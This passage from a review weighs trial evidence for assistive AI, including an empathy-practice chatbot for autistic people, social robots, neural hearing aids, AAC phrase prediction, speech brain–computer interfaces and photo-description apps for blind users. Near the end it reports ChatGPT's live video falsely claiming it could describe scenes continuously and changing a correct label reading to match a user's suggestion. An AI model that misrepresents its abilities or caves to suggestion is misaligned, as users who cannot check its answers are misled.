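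Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in The Transmitter that most autistic children can recognise emotions but have trouble using the context to understand them and decide what to do. If she is right, a more accurate classifier would still teach the wrong skill. High accuracy in emotion recognition is therefore weak evidence of benefit. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* describes a system that identified autistic children's emotions from their faces and voices with 88.25% accuracy, but the test did not measure whether the system improved anyone's life.

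### Noora

Noora is a chatbot for practising empathetic replies. It reads out a statement such as "My current job is too stressful", and the user marks it as positive, neutral or negative before typing or speaking a reply. Noora then grades the reply and explains the grade. If it grades the reply as unempathetic, it suggests a better one.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* describes how Koegel, Ponder and colleagues confined GPT-4, a general model, to this job. They wrote or checked about 330 opening statements and all the sample answers beforehand, so GPT-4 produced only the grades and comments. Users could not choose a topic or start an open conversation. The researchers set these limits partly because autistic adults may place a lot of trust in chatbots, and because they did not want Noora to replace friends. The limits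 are mostly built into the app, so they depend much less on the model refusing requests than the written instructions tested in OffTopicEval did.

The restrictions kept Noora to its purpose, but its grading was less reliable. Two people checked 300 of its grades and agreed with 85% of them. They found 95% of its comments satisfactory and none toxic. Noora tended to be too strict. When it mentioned feeling stressed, one participant answered "Sorry to hear that. Me too." The checkers accepted this, but Noora marked it wrong for moving the focus to the participant. Someone who uses Noora because they find replies hard to judge may not realise that the grade is wrong, and could stop giving a good answer.

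Koegel and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 30 autistic people. Half used Noora for about four weeks, aiming for ten replies a day, five days a week, and half joined a waiting list. Before and after this period, each participant had a 20-minute video conversation with a specialist, who worked in at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news. The score was the percentage of these that the participant answered with empathy.

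| Group | Average before | Average after | Difference between the averages | Average gain as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noora | 16.67% | 50.94% | 34.27 points | 37.67 points |
| Waiting list | 28.87% | 31.40% | 2.53 points | 2.53 points |

The last two columns should match, because everyone completed both conversations, but they differ by about three points for the Noora group. By either figure, the Noora group gained much more than the waiting-list group. The statistical test compared each Noora user with each person on the waiting list, for 15 × 15 = 225 pairs. Its result, U = 35, means that the Noora user improved more in about 190 pairs (84%), counting ties as half.

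In 28 of the 30 final conversations, the specialist did not know whether the participant had used Noora. A second scorer, who also did not know, checked a third of all the recordings and agreed with 88% of the scores. This is better evidence than ratings from parents who knew which children had worn the glasses. Koegel says in Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025) that many studies show improvement within a program without showing that it carries over to real life. The video conversations were meant to test whether it does, but talking with a specialist who offers prepared statements is still different from chatting with a colleague.

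A fault in Noora showed the wrong kinds of statement to the first ten people assigned to use it, so the researchers removed them and recruited ten others. Two thirds of the final Noora group therefore joined after the original random assignment. This weakens the trial's main protection against bias, because the replacements may have differed from the waiting-list group in ways that nobody measured.

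Participants' own ratings changed less than their scores. The number feeling confident or very confident about responding to other people's good or bad news rose from seven to nine of the 15 Noora users, and fell from six to four on the waiting list. Koegel and colleagues reported no unintended effects, but they did not follow participants after the practice period or measure friendships or employment. They say future work should examine whether wrong grades harm users. The trial's registration lists an estimated 540 participants, according to FindATrial's *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism*, so much larger studies may follow.

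A second study, described in Dolan (2026), *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, followed three autistic interns at a hospital who used Noora before or after their shifts. Their job coaches slipped emotional remarks into everyday conversation and recorded the replies. The interns started using Noora at different times so that the researchers could see whether each person's replies improved only after starting. All three improved, and one went from giving empathetic replies about half the time to between 75% and 100% of the time. The study shows that a benefit at work is possible, but it included only three people, and the coaches both made the remarks and recorded the replies, so it does not show how common the benefit would be.

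The two Noora studies also bear on Kasari's criticism of the glasses. In the randomised trial, participants correctly marked statements as positive, neutral or negative 93% of the time, but their replies in conversation were usually unempathetic at first. They could generally recognise bad news but had trouble wording a response. This isn't conclusive, because written statements are easier to read than faces, but it suggests that this group needed practice in replying more than practice in recognising emotions.

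### Autistic critics and the developers' reply

Some autistic people object to the goal of such training. They point to the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other and that the autistic person is not solely at fault. A tool that trains autistic people to sound more conventional does not help non-autistic people understand them.

Autism Answers Back's *Noora*, a blog post by an autistic critic, applies this argument to the trial. It objects that the title of Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) implies that autistic people lack empathy. The post calls the training "mimicry" because users earn praise for matching the researchers' idea of a good reply. It also lists outcomes the trial left out, such as whether conversations felt better to the autistic participants, whether they became less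 lonely, and whether their partners understood them more. The critic would prefer a tool that trains both sides, uses sample answers written by autistic people, and lets users choose which style to practise.

Koegel and colleagues discuss the double empathy problem and accept that many autistic people prefer accommodation to training. They reply that others want to improve their social communication, and that 51 of the 53 people they asked said so. Twenty autistic people tried Noora before the trial and suggested changes. The researchers say Noora accepts many different replies as correct, and 14 of the 15 users would recommend it.

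This is a good reply to the charge that the training was imposed on people who did not want it, but it does not address the point about measurement. A participant can want better conversations and score higher on the researchers' scale without the conversations getting any better for them. The strict grading strengthens the criticism somewhat, because "Me too" is a normal way to show sympathy and Noora treated it as an error. As with the obstacle warner's threshold, the developers made a value choice within a very narrow task, here about what counts as empathy.

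A future trial could test the critics' objection that the training is mimicry by having both people rate how well they felt understood after each conversation. The non-autistic partner would not know whether the other person had trained. Autistic participants could also rate how tiring the conversation was. If scores for empathetic replies rose but these ratings did not improve, the objection would look correct.

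### Social robots

Social robots usually help autistic children practise a few set skills, such as taking turns or copying a movement. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (*Science Robotics*, December 2025) reports the most important recent trials. The table gives their results alongside those of *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted therapy* (Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen, 2025).

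| Trial | Children | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot therapy in a clinic, 12 sessions | 69, average age 4.4 | Conventional therapy | Equivalent outcomes, more engagement with the robot |
| Simpler robot set-up for schools or homes, 5 sessions | 63, average age 5.9 | Conventional therapy | Equivalent outcomes |
| Robot dog, 5 sessions | 65 with autism or Down syndrome, aged 7–16 | Live therapy dog, or no treatment | Live dog did better than the robot and no treatment |

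In the first two results, the two treatments had similar effects, which seems encouraging because therapists are scarce. However, the effects would also be similar if neither treatment worked. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that they had no comparison group of children who received no therapy. The case for the robots therefore depends on earlier evidence that conventional therapy works.

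Equivalent outcomes would still be valuable if the robot saved therapists' time, but in the clinic trial a human mediator worked alongside it. The robot seems to have been a therapist's tool with a narrow task, whatever software controlled it, and the trial doesn't show what would happen if a family used it alone. More engagement, which the researchers measured through smiling and eye contact, may make therapy more pleasant for a child, but it did not lead to better outcomes than conventional therapy in this trial.

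The robot-dog trial shows why the choice of comparison matters. Van Der Steen and colleagues compared the robot with both a live dog and no treatment, and measured outcomes with parent questionnaires. The live dog produced greater gains in emotional attunement and regulation than the robot or no treatment, according to *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*. Some children nevertheless responded strongly to the robot. Knowing which children do would help families choose between the two, but the robot group, with 21 children, was too small to determine this.

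Other trials have had more favourable results. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes one in which 73 children received a behavioural therapy with a robot, the same therapy without one, or standard care. The robot group improved the most in social communication. *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a similar advantage over therapy led by a person.

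Pooling the trials doesn't settle the disagreement. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* combined five studies of social skills, covering 151 autistic children, and found an average benefit of 0.45 standard deviations. This result was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the data fit anything from moderate harm to a very large benefit. The studies also measured different things, including eye contact, gestures and questionnaire scores, so the average would be hard to interpret even if it were significant.

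### Cognitive aids

Noora and Superpower Glass are training tools, which should leave the user with a skill after they stop using them. A prompting aid, which reminds someone of an appointment or talks them through making a meal, only has to work while the person is using it. It would be unreasonable to expect someone with dementia to remember the steps without it. Trials should therefore test training tools after use and prompting aids during use. By this standard, the loss of the gains from Superpower Glass was a serious failure, but a similar loss would be normal for a reminder app.

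*AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* describes trials of AI for cognitive difficulties. Most of those it lists under emotional regulation tested training or therapy for people with ADHD. In one, children read stories with their parents and a chatbot, and their emotional control improved about as much as it did with professional social workers. In another, a chatbot offering cognitive behavioural therapy improved emotional regulation in adults. These results concern how people manage their feelings, which may affect daily tasks, but they don't measure whether people complete those tasks.

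Tablet apps for autistic children have produced mixed results that are also useful for judging cognitive aids. *Effectiveness of Digital Health Technologies in the Management of Autism Spectrum Disorder* reviews a trial in which children using an app to learn the meaning of words mastered about 50 more items than children on a waiting list, a gain they kept a month later. Another app improved some visual and fine motor skills but not scores on the trial's main outcome measure, a broad checklist for evaluating autism treatment. Two further trials found no significant difference on their main outcomes. Apps seem to teach specific items more easily than they improve a child's general functioning, so a maker that reports only progress within its own app will tend to overstate the app's usefulness.

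None of these trials tested a prompting, reminder or step-by-step aid for people with dementia, a brain injury or an intellectual disability, so they can't show whether such aids help people finish tasks, live more independently or need less help from carers. A trial could test this by having each person do the same familiar tasks with and without the aid, in random order. An observer would count the steps completed without help, and the researchers would record the carer's time separately.

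Trials need to measure independence and carer time separately because an aid can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose a man with dementia needs help with four of the ten steps in making tea, and an aid reduces this to two. If helping with a step takes a minute, the aid saves his carer two minutes per cup. If the carer spends ten minutes a day charging the device and correcting its settings, the aid saves time overall only when he makes more than five cups a day. He may prefer the aid even when it saves no time, because he does more of the work himself. The carer may prefer it too if it lets them leave the room.

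The trial would also have to record wrong, missed and repeated prompts, and how people respond to them. Someone with a good memory would probably ignore a second reminder to take the same tablet, while someone with severe memory loss might take a double dose.

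## Controlled tests of hearing and speech aids

Researchers can measure the benefit of a hearing or speech aid more easily than they can measure social skill. They can play sentences in noise and count the words a listener repeats correctly, or time someone writing a message. These tests also show how much opportunity the user has to catch errors.

### How a neural hearing aid removes noise

Phonak's neural filter splits each short slice of sound into 64 frequency bands and multiplies each band by an estimated mask. In the setting that did best in recent tests, the hearing aid combines its microphone signals before filtering to emphasize sound from one direction, usually the front, a technique called beamforming. After filtering, the hearing aid amplifies the sound to suit the wearer's hearing loss.

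Each mask value is a complex number, so it changes the timing of the sound wave as well as its strength. Suppose the speech in one band is S = 1, and equally strong noise arrives a quarter of a cycle out of step, so N = i. The microphone picks up X = 1 + i, and the ideal mask is

M = S/X = 1/(1 + i) = (1 − i)/2.

This reduces the sound's strength to 71% and shifts it by an eighth of a cycle, which recovers the speech exactly. A filter that changed only the strength would leave the wave out of step with the speech. Conventional noise reduction usually changes only the strength and uses fewer frequency bands, according to *DNN-Based Noise Reduction Significantly Improves Bimodal Benefit in Background Noise*.

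Slow processing causes an echo because many wearers hear each sound directly and then hear the amplified copy. In a trial by Folkeard and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants wore open or vented earpieces, which let some direct sound through. *Target Speaker Identification* (2026) gives a system with a 4-millisecond delay as an example of what speech amplification requires. A syllable lasts around 200 milliseconds, so the neural network has to process each slice of sound before the word is complete. The network also has to run on a tiny battery, and Phonak spent more than four years building a chip for it, according to HearingTracker.

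A network trained to keep speech and remove other sounds might remove a smoke alarm. If the mask in the alarm's frequency band were 0.1, the hearing aid would play the alarm 20 decibels (dB) quieter, or about a quarter as loud to the ear. A maker could stop the mask from falling below 0.3, which would limit the reduction to about 10 dB, but wearers would then hear more noise in a restaurant. Setting this limit, like setting the obstacle warner's threshold, requires deciding which error is worse.

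Folkeard and colleagues asked participants how aware they were of background noise and counted less awareness as better. They acknowledge that they did not ask whether participants preferred being less aware, and they did not test alarms. Marquardt, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Directionality System for Hearing Aids Incorporating Deep Neural Networks*, say that conventional systems often improve speech from the front but reduce awareness of other sounds. They claim that the network they developed at the hearing-aid maker Starkey preserves that awareness.

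### Comparisons with conventional hearing aids

Conventional noise reduction makes listening more comfortable but has not helped people recognise more words, according to Hanegan and colleagues. Some of the experimental neural networks they reviewed improved speech understanding by 46 to 65 percentage points. Hearing aids already on sale have shown much smaller gains.

Folkeard and colleagues tested the Phonak aid on 20 experienced hearing-aid wearers aged 63 to 86, who did not know which setting was active. The speech was as loud as the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB). The table compares the neural filter with the same aid's conventional noise reduction, both combined with beamforming. The differences are in adjusted units that are close to percentage points for mid-range scores.

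| Direction of speech | Noise | Neural filter compared with conventional setting |
|---|---|---|
| Front | Six people talking | No significant difference |
| Front | Steady noise | 11.5 points better |
| Side | Six people talking | 11.9 points better |
| Side | Steady noise | No significant difference; all settings scored 89–95% |

The condition in the first row most resembles facing a friend in a crowded restaurant. There, beamforming improved speech recognition by an average of 25%, while the neural filter alone did no better than no noise reduction. Folkeard and colleagues suspect the filter misclassified parts of the other six voices as the speech it was meant to keep.

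The third row probably overstates the filter's benefit. The neural setting beat the conventional one but was not significantly better than a setting with no noise reduction or beamforming. The conventional setting used a different kind of beamforming, which combines the microphones of both hearing aids and may have suppressed the voice from the side. Across all conditions, participants reported less listening effort with the neural setting than with the conventional one, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

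*Effectiveness of deep neural networks in hearing aids* (2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern for Starkey's neural mode. Twenty adults, averaging 77 years old, took four tests in both the neural mode and the aid's default program. They did better with the neural mode in the three tests with a babble of voices, but not in the fourth, which used nonsense syllables in steady noise. Two of the three gains were small, and one of those (P = 0.046) would not meet the stricter significance threshold that Voss and colleagues used for Superpower Glass. On a dummy head, the neural mode improved the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 13 dB, compared with a little over 7 dB for the default program in difficult settings. Measurements on a dummy may therefore overstate how much more people will understand.

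Both studies had authors employed by the hearing aid's maker or its parent company. A newer company, Fortell, reports a much larger gain. ClearHealthCosts' *Fortell hearing aids* (2026) reports that Fortell's aid improved understanding of speech in noise by 9.2 dB, against 3.1 dB for a Phonak aid that also used a neural filter. With the 6.1 dB difference, a listener could cope with about four times as much noise power. The researchers set their goals in advance, which makes the result more credible. However, a Fortell co-founder was the study's first author, according to Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *Inside Fortell's Push Into the Prescription Hearing Aid Market*. The study also compared two neural aids, so it does not show the gain over a conventional one.

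Fortell has since retrained its network on more recordings. It compared the new version with the old one on a dummy head, according to Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *Fortell Introduces AI 2.0 Hearing Aid Update with Improved Speech-in-Noise Performance*. So a single-function model can change while its product name stays the same, as the general model behind Be My AI did.

Laboratory preferences do not always carry over to daily life. Picou, Branscome and colleagues (2026), in *Do Adolescent Hearing Aid Users Prefer Digital Noise Reduction to Be Activated?*, gave Phonak hearing aids to 15 wearers aged 10 to 17, who could adjust an advanced form of noise reduction with a phone app. The paper does not describe this feature as a neural network, and it has co-authors from Phonak's parent company. In blind laboratory comparisons, 80% of participants preferred the feature on, although it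 did not help them understand more speech. At home they seldom used the app and, on average, did not turn the feature on in situations they found difficult.

The Starkey study also included four weeks of use at home, with participants answering questions on their phones. In a random 30% of trials, the hearing aid played the sound that signals the neural mode but changed nothing else, which helped control for expectations. The home ratings favoured the neural mode, as the laboratory tests had. But the researchers had told participants to use it at least twice a day, so the ratings don't show how often people would choose to use it.

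### Typing aids and authorship

Some people who cannot speak or use their hands type by looking at letters on a screen. To speed this up, designers of AAC systems try to produce more words from fewer letters. One method is abbreviation expansion, in which the user types the first letter of each word and a language model proposes whole phrases. Of the phrases that match the letters, the model ranks highest those that are most probable in the conversation:

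P(phrase | letters, conversation) ∝ P(phrase | conversation).

For example, "cytdtr" could stand for "Can you turn down the radio" or "Could you take down the rubbish". If someone has just put music on, the first should rank higher. Typing that sentence in full takes 27 keystrokes, including spaces. Typing the six initials and selecting the sentence takes seven actions, which is 74% fewer. The percentage of time saved is smaller because the user has to read the suggestions. If each action takes a second and reading takes ten, the sentence takes 17 seconds instead of 27.

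Google's SpeakFaster, an early test of language models as speech aids, uses a restricted general model with an eye-gaze keyboard. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) reports that two people with ALS entered text 29% to 60% faster with it than with conventional word suggestions, while making fewer movements. At those rates, someone who typed 10 words a minute would reach 13 to 16. That is still far slower than conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

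In the radio example, if the right phrase is missing from the list, the user has spent 16 seconds and still has 27 seconds of typing to do, so abbreviations save time on average only if the right phrase appears more than about 62% of the time. The time saved can also tempt people to say something they did not mean, because accepting a nearly right phrase takes one second and typing the exact words takes 27. Someone who meant "I can't talk right now" might settle for "I can't think right now", which has the same initials, and leave the listener worried about their health.

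Having users approve every phrase before anyone hears it is a good safeguard for those who read easily and have time to check, because they know what they meant. But users may approve a phrase only because it is close enough to avoid more typing. Approval is also a weaker safeguard when someone else gives it.

In *Helping or Homogenizing?*, Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues (2025) had 16 trainee speech therapists prepare photographs for children who speak few words. The trainees marked areas that play a spoken word when the child touches them. In one condition, GPT-4o suggested the areas and words, and the trainees could edit or delete them. They worked faster and felt more confident with the suggestions, but accepted most of them with few changes, and their displays became more alike. The suggested words were often better suited to the children's stage of development, but the displays tended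 to have too many touch areas and fewer words for socialising.

The shortage of social words may have come from instructing GPT-4o to focus mainly on objects and activities in the picture. A child given such a display might be able to say "ball" but not ask a friend to play. The child never sees the rejected words, so the argument that the user approves each phrase does not apply. The study is only indirect evidence about adults who choose their own phrases, because the trainees had no message of their own to compare with the suggestions. A direct test would ask AAC users to write out their full message and then express it with the aid, and would measure how often they accept a phrase with a different meaning.

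### Speech from brain signals

A speech brain–computer interface (BCI) turns the brain activity of someone trying to speak into words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a man with ALS used for nearly two years. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a single-function neural network uses their signals to estimate the probability of each of 39 English speech sounds. Language models then find the most likely words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000. After he finishes speaking, a large language model helps choose among the candidate sentences, but only by ranking them.

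The table shows how much accuracy has improved since 2023. The earlier error rates and speeds are from *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*.

| Test | Participants | Vocabulary | Word error rate | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first system | 1 | 125,000 | 23.8% | 62 |
| 2023, second system | 1 | 1,024 | 25% | 78 |
| 2026, trying to speak aloud | 1 | Over 125,000 | Under 1% | 31 |
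| 2026, mouthing words silently | 1 | Over 125,000 | 3.5% | 50 |

Limiting the first system to 50 words cut its error rate to 9.1% but left out most of what people might want to say. Card and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy in 2024 with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. That result came from the same man as the 2026 figures, so it does not show that the method works for other people. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports 73.1% of Mandarin characters correct at about 50 characters a minute. In that test, the system used recorded sound to detect when speech began, so the result does not show that it would work for someone who makes no sound.

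The main figures in the 2026 paper, over 99% accuracy and 56 words a minute, come from different conditions. The man reached that accuracy when reading out sentences from a screen. The speed is his average in everyday use, where he rated 53.3% of 183,060 sentences as completely correct straight away. If errors were independent, 99.2% accuracy per word would make 92% of sentences of his average length, 10.7 words, completely correct (0.992^10.7). The 96.5% accuracy of silent speech would make 68% completely correct, and his 53.3% corresponds to about 94% accuracy per word. Card and colleagues report that fatigue, speaking rate, sentence length and topic affected accuracy. Earlier versions of the decoder handled many of the sentences.

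Even so, the BCI helped him greatly in daily life. His head-controlled mouse had let him type 6.3 words a minute. With the BCI, he talked with family and friends and kept a full-time job, and he used it for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up. The BCI required brain surgery and wires through the skin, and the equipment was too bulky to use away from home.

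His ratings are useful evidence on authorship because he recorded when the words were wrong. He corrected 12.9% of the sentences but left another 26.1% that he rated "mostly correct", by which he meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right. One of these was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", and a listener could not tell which words were wrong. He may have left many of these sentences alone because people understood him anyway, but the result suggests that people leave errors uncorrected when fixing them takes effort.

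### Privacy and unintended output

A speech decoder is narrow because it only turns attempts to speak into words. It can't search a person's memories or answer a question. But the decoder in the 2026 study ran continuously, so it had to distinguish attempted speech from other brain activity. *Don't put words in my mouth* (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025) reports that hearing speech can falsely activate a brain-computer interface. During a conversation, this could make the system produce words the user never tried to say.

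Card and colleagues' system also saved the man's brain signals and the decoded sentences to improve later versions of the decoder. He produced nearly two million words with the system, including private talk with his family. He could turn on a privacy mode, in which the system worked normally but saved nothing. This mode did not stop unintended words from appearing on the screen. The researchers have not released his home recordings or transcripts, to protect his privacy.

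He could also decide whether a synthetic voice read a sentence aloud and whether a profanity filter was on, a choice that deaf viewers of automatic captions may not get. He could adjust how easily his brain activity triggered a mouse click. A low threshold makes clicking easier but produces more accidental clicks, so this setting is a working example of the slider suggested for the obstacle warner.

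### What the user can check first

The outputs differ in how much the user can check before they take effect.

| Output | What the user can check first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound from a neural hearing aid | Nothing | The filter removes a sound the wearer needed |
| A suggested phrase | The whole phrase | The user accepts a near miss, or someone else approves it |
| Speech from a BCI | The text, before the voice reads it | Someone reads the screen first, or the user leaves an error |
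| A mouse click from a BCI | The pointer's position, but not the click | An accidental click sends an unfinished message |

Users have the best chance of catching a mistake when the output is text, although checking it takes some of the time the aid was meant to save. The transformer version of the BCI typically took about 1.8 seconds to finalise a sentence, and reading it through would add a noticeable pause to a conversation. For clicks, a maker could require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email.

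A check like this would take too long in a hearing aid. The wearer can switch the filter off and compare, but that helps only if they already suspect they are missing something. Makers therefore need to test before sale whether wearers can still hear alarms, doorbells and voices from behind with the filter on.

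## Studies of assistive AI in daily use

Researchers choose the task in a controlled test, while participants in a diary study use a tool in their own lives for days or weeks and record what they wanted from it and whether they got it. A log study uses records that the software keeps, such as photographs and answers. Many recent studies combine diaries and logs, which lets researchers see what people ask and what they do when an answer doesn't help.

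These methods have a serious gap for judging safety because participants can't record errors they didn't notice. The samples are also small. Researchers often ask for a minimum number of entries, so the counts don't show how often people would otherwise use the tool. The most detailed recent studies involve blind and low-vision people and provide little evidence about daily use of captions or memory aids.

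### Be My AI in the home

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao et al., 2026), a study led from the University of Maryland, followed 11 blind people using Be My AI, a restricted general model. Two others enrolled but withdrew. Participants first tried five tasks in a laboratory, such as finding an exit door, and learned ways to steer the answers, for example by asking for less detail or explaining their goal. They then used the app in daily life for ten days, keeping diaries, and discussed the results in an interview. The researchers collected 55 conversations from the laboratory and 363 from the diaries.

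The median diary conversation had three exchanges, and the longest had 21. In a typical conversation the user entered 10 words and Be My AI replied with 160, partly because the app describes the whole photograph before the user can ask anything. Six participants considered this a critical limitation. One who only wanted to find her keys had to listen to a description of the room first. Another, looking for her TV remote, would have preferred to hear that it wasn't in the picture so that she could take another.

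Participants reported success in most of the diary conversations. The researchers sorted these into 286 short successful ones, 53 unsuccessful ones and 24 long ones with mixed results, so the success rate was 79%, or 85% if the mixed ones count as successes. But participants judged success themselves, and they could be generous. In the laboratory, one participant told the app its answer was "helpful" although she had not managed to find the door from its answers alone. Most diary conversations also took place in easy conditions, with about 88% in familiar surroundings and 85% when the user was not in a hurry.

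Many failures came from poor photographs, especially of text on bottles and packets. Taking more pictures solved about two thirds of these cases, but the app's advice on how to take them was often too general to help. For example, the advice was to hold the camera steady when the label was out of the frame. In other cases the model misread what was in the picture. It gave February 2024 as the expiry date on a bag of salad that the user knew couldn't be that old. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

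A correct answer can also be of little help. Robinson (2026), in a University of Maryland news article, describes a participant who photographed a pan of sausages and asked whether they were brown yet. The app replied that some spots were still slightly pink. He kept taking photographs and asking, about four times in all, until the food was cooked. He told the researchers he wanted advice, such as "Maybe it still looks pretty pink—stir a little more, maybe about five minutes."

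Each of those answers would have scored full marks on an accuracy test if the sausages were still pink. But the advice he wanted would have been riskier to give. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues point out that current models estimate time poorly from pictures, and a photograph doesn't show whether a sausage is cooked inside. A safer answer might have told him to stir the pan and take another picture in a few minutes, without implying that the food would then be ready to eat.

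The diaries also show how people treat limits on what a tool is meant for. Several participants asked for advice about medicines, and the app appropriately referred them to professionals. About 10% of the diary conversations included questions about where something was or which way to turn, although the app's terms rule out using it as a mobility aid. Many of these were harmless searches for household objects, but it is hard for a user to tell when looking for something, such as a door, becomes using the app to navigate.

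### Wrong answers that users trusted

Researchers have to check the answers themselves to find errors that users miss. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, a two-week diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people in late 2024. The participants used VisionPal, an app the researchers built to resemble Seeing AI, Microsoft's photo-description app. VisionPal ran on GPT-4o, which was instructed to keep its first description to one sentence but was not otherwise restricted.

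The researchers compared the app's output with the photographs in 551 entries. About 92% of the first descriptions contained no invented details. The app did much worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%. When the question was about text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained at least one invented detail. Some of these mistakes would be very hard to notice by ear, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg, or a slightly wrong cooking time.

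Follow-up questions are probably harder, because people ask them about small print and other details that a general description leaves out. Still, a user who hears an accurate description may reasonably conclude that the app interprets the picture well, and then ask about the dose, where it is far less reliable.

Participants rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Only 26 of the 446 rated entries (6%) received one of the two lowest scores. These low scores typically came from people who had checked the answer immediately, by acting on it or asking a sighted person. The app gave one person the wrong aeroplane seat number, which they discovered while boarding. If the 22.2% error rate applies to all 626 follow-up questions, about 139 answers were wrong, so participants probably did not notice many of the errors. The ratings are not enough to confirm this, because each one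 covered a whole conversation and some conversations have no rating.

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites a test in which blind and low-vision participants found only half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even after repeated attempts, perhaps because the food packages in the test felt alike. If VisionPal's users also caught half, about 11 in every 100 follow-up answers would contain an undetected error (22.2% × 0.5). The two studies used different tasks, so this is only an illustration.

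VisionPal's refusals were inconsistent too. It declined to read names or addresses on letters for some participants, but read out salary details and medical labels with full names for others. The researchers had set no rule about private information, so users could not predict when it would refuse.

### ChatGPT's live video

Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tested a general assistant that uses live video from the phone's camera while the user talks to it. Eight blind or low-vision people each spent two hours on everyday tasks, indoors and outdoors, with two researchers beside them. Unlike a diary study, this allowed the researchers to compare ChatGPT's responses with the video. ChatGPT directed one participant to a staircase behind her, but the recording showed that there was no staircase.

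ChatGPT did well when the user held something still in front of the camera. It picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa for one participant and helped another tilt a label away from the light until the text was readable. It did much worse when the person or the camera moved. Its directions were mostly wrong or unclear, and it sometimes sent people back to places they had already searched.

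It also spoke only when someone spoke to it. One man asked it to tell him when the main label on a spice bottle came into view. It agreed, but said nothing as he turned the bottle all the way round. Six participants asked whether it could describe things continuously, and it wrongly said it could. A woman looking for an umbrella asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it.

When the camera did not show the answer, ChatGPT often gave a likely one. When asked about the calories in a carton of juice, it gave a typical range of 150 to 170, but the cartons in the test had 35 or 100. It told a participant facing a wooden door that the lift should be behind it and, when questioned, said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It also asked blind people to read labels and look for signs themselves.

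OpenAI displayed an on-screen warning against using the feature for live navigation or decisions affecting health or safety, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it. Limits that rely on users to follow them, like those Be My Eyes publishes, cannot work if users cannot learn what they are.

Some participants still got useful help with walking by combining ChatGPT's descriptions with their own skills. When a woman with a little sight told ChatGPT that she couldn't see the glass doors it had mentioned, it directed her towards the bright area, and she reached the entrance while listening for people coming in. Others used their canes to detect obstacles and asked ChatGPT only about signs and lifts, which a cane can't find.

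### How users check answers

*Cripping AI* (2026) describes how blind people build an understanding of their surroundings from several tools, other people and their own senses. Whether they check an answer depends on the stakes, whether they can check it and how believable it sounds, according to earlier research reviewed in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025).

The checks people use have different weaknesses.

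| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Rejecting an old expiry date on fresh salad | Misses plausible errors |
| Touch, hearing or a cane | Walking to the supposed exit and feeling for the door | Cannot confirm print or colour |
| Asking again or taking another photograph | Repeating a question about black, grey or navy clothes | The same model may repeat its mistake |
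| Challenging the answer | Asking whether a price is really $69.99 | The model may simply agree |
| A second app | Comparing two readings of a medical report | Both apps may use similar models |
| A sighted person | Asking someone to read a medicine label | Takes time and gives up privacy |

In the Maryland study, participants checked the apps' answers about locations more often than those about text, probably because they could walk over and touch what they were looking for. They generally accepted an answer about printed text if it fitted their expectations, but for medicine labels and medical reports, some asked a sighted person or compared several apps.

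Checking one app's answer with a second app helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each app is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 4% of cases, and they will agree on the same wrong answer even less often. If both run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the second app adds no protection. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that Seeing AI and Be My AI both use models like GPT-4V, an earlier version of the model behind VisionPal, so different apps may make the same mistakes.

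Challenging the answer is even less reliable. When Be My AI priced a dog bed at $699.90, a participant asked whether the label actually read $69.99, and the app corrected itself. The researchers could not tell whether it had checked the picture again or just accepted his suggestion. In Chang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT correctly identified two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when a participant asked whether they might be peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and insisted that the label gave that scent. Asking a neutral question in a new conversation, such as "What does the label say?", would avoid suggesting an answer but would still rely on the same model.

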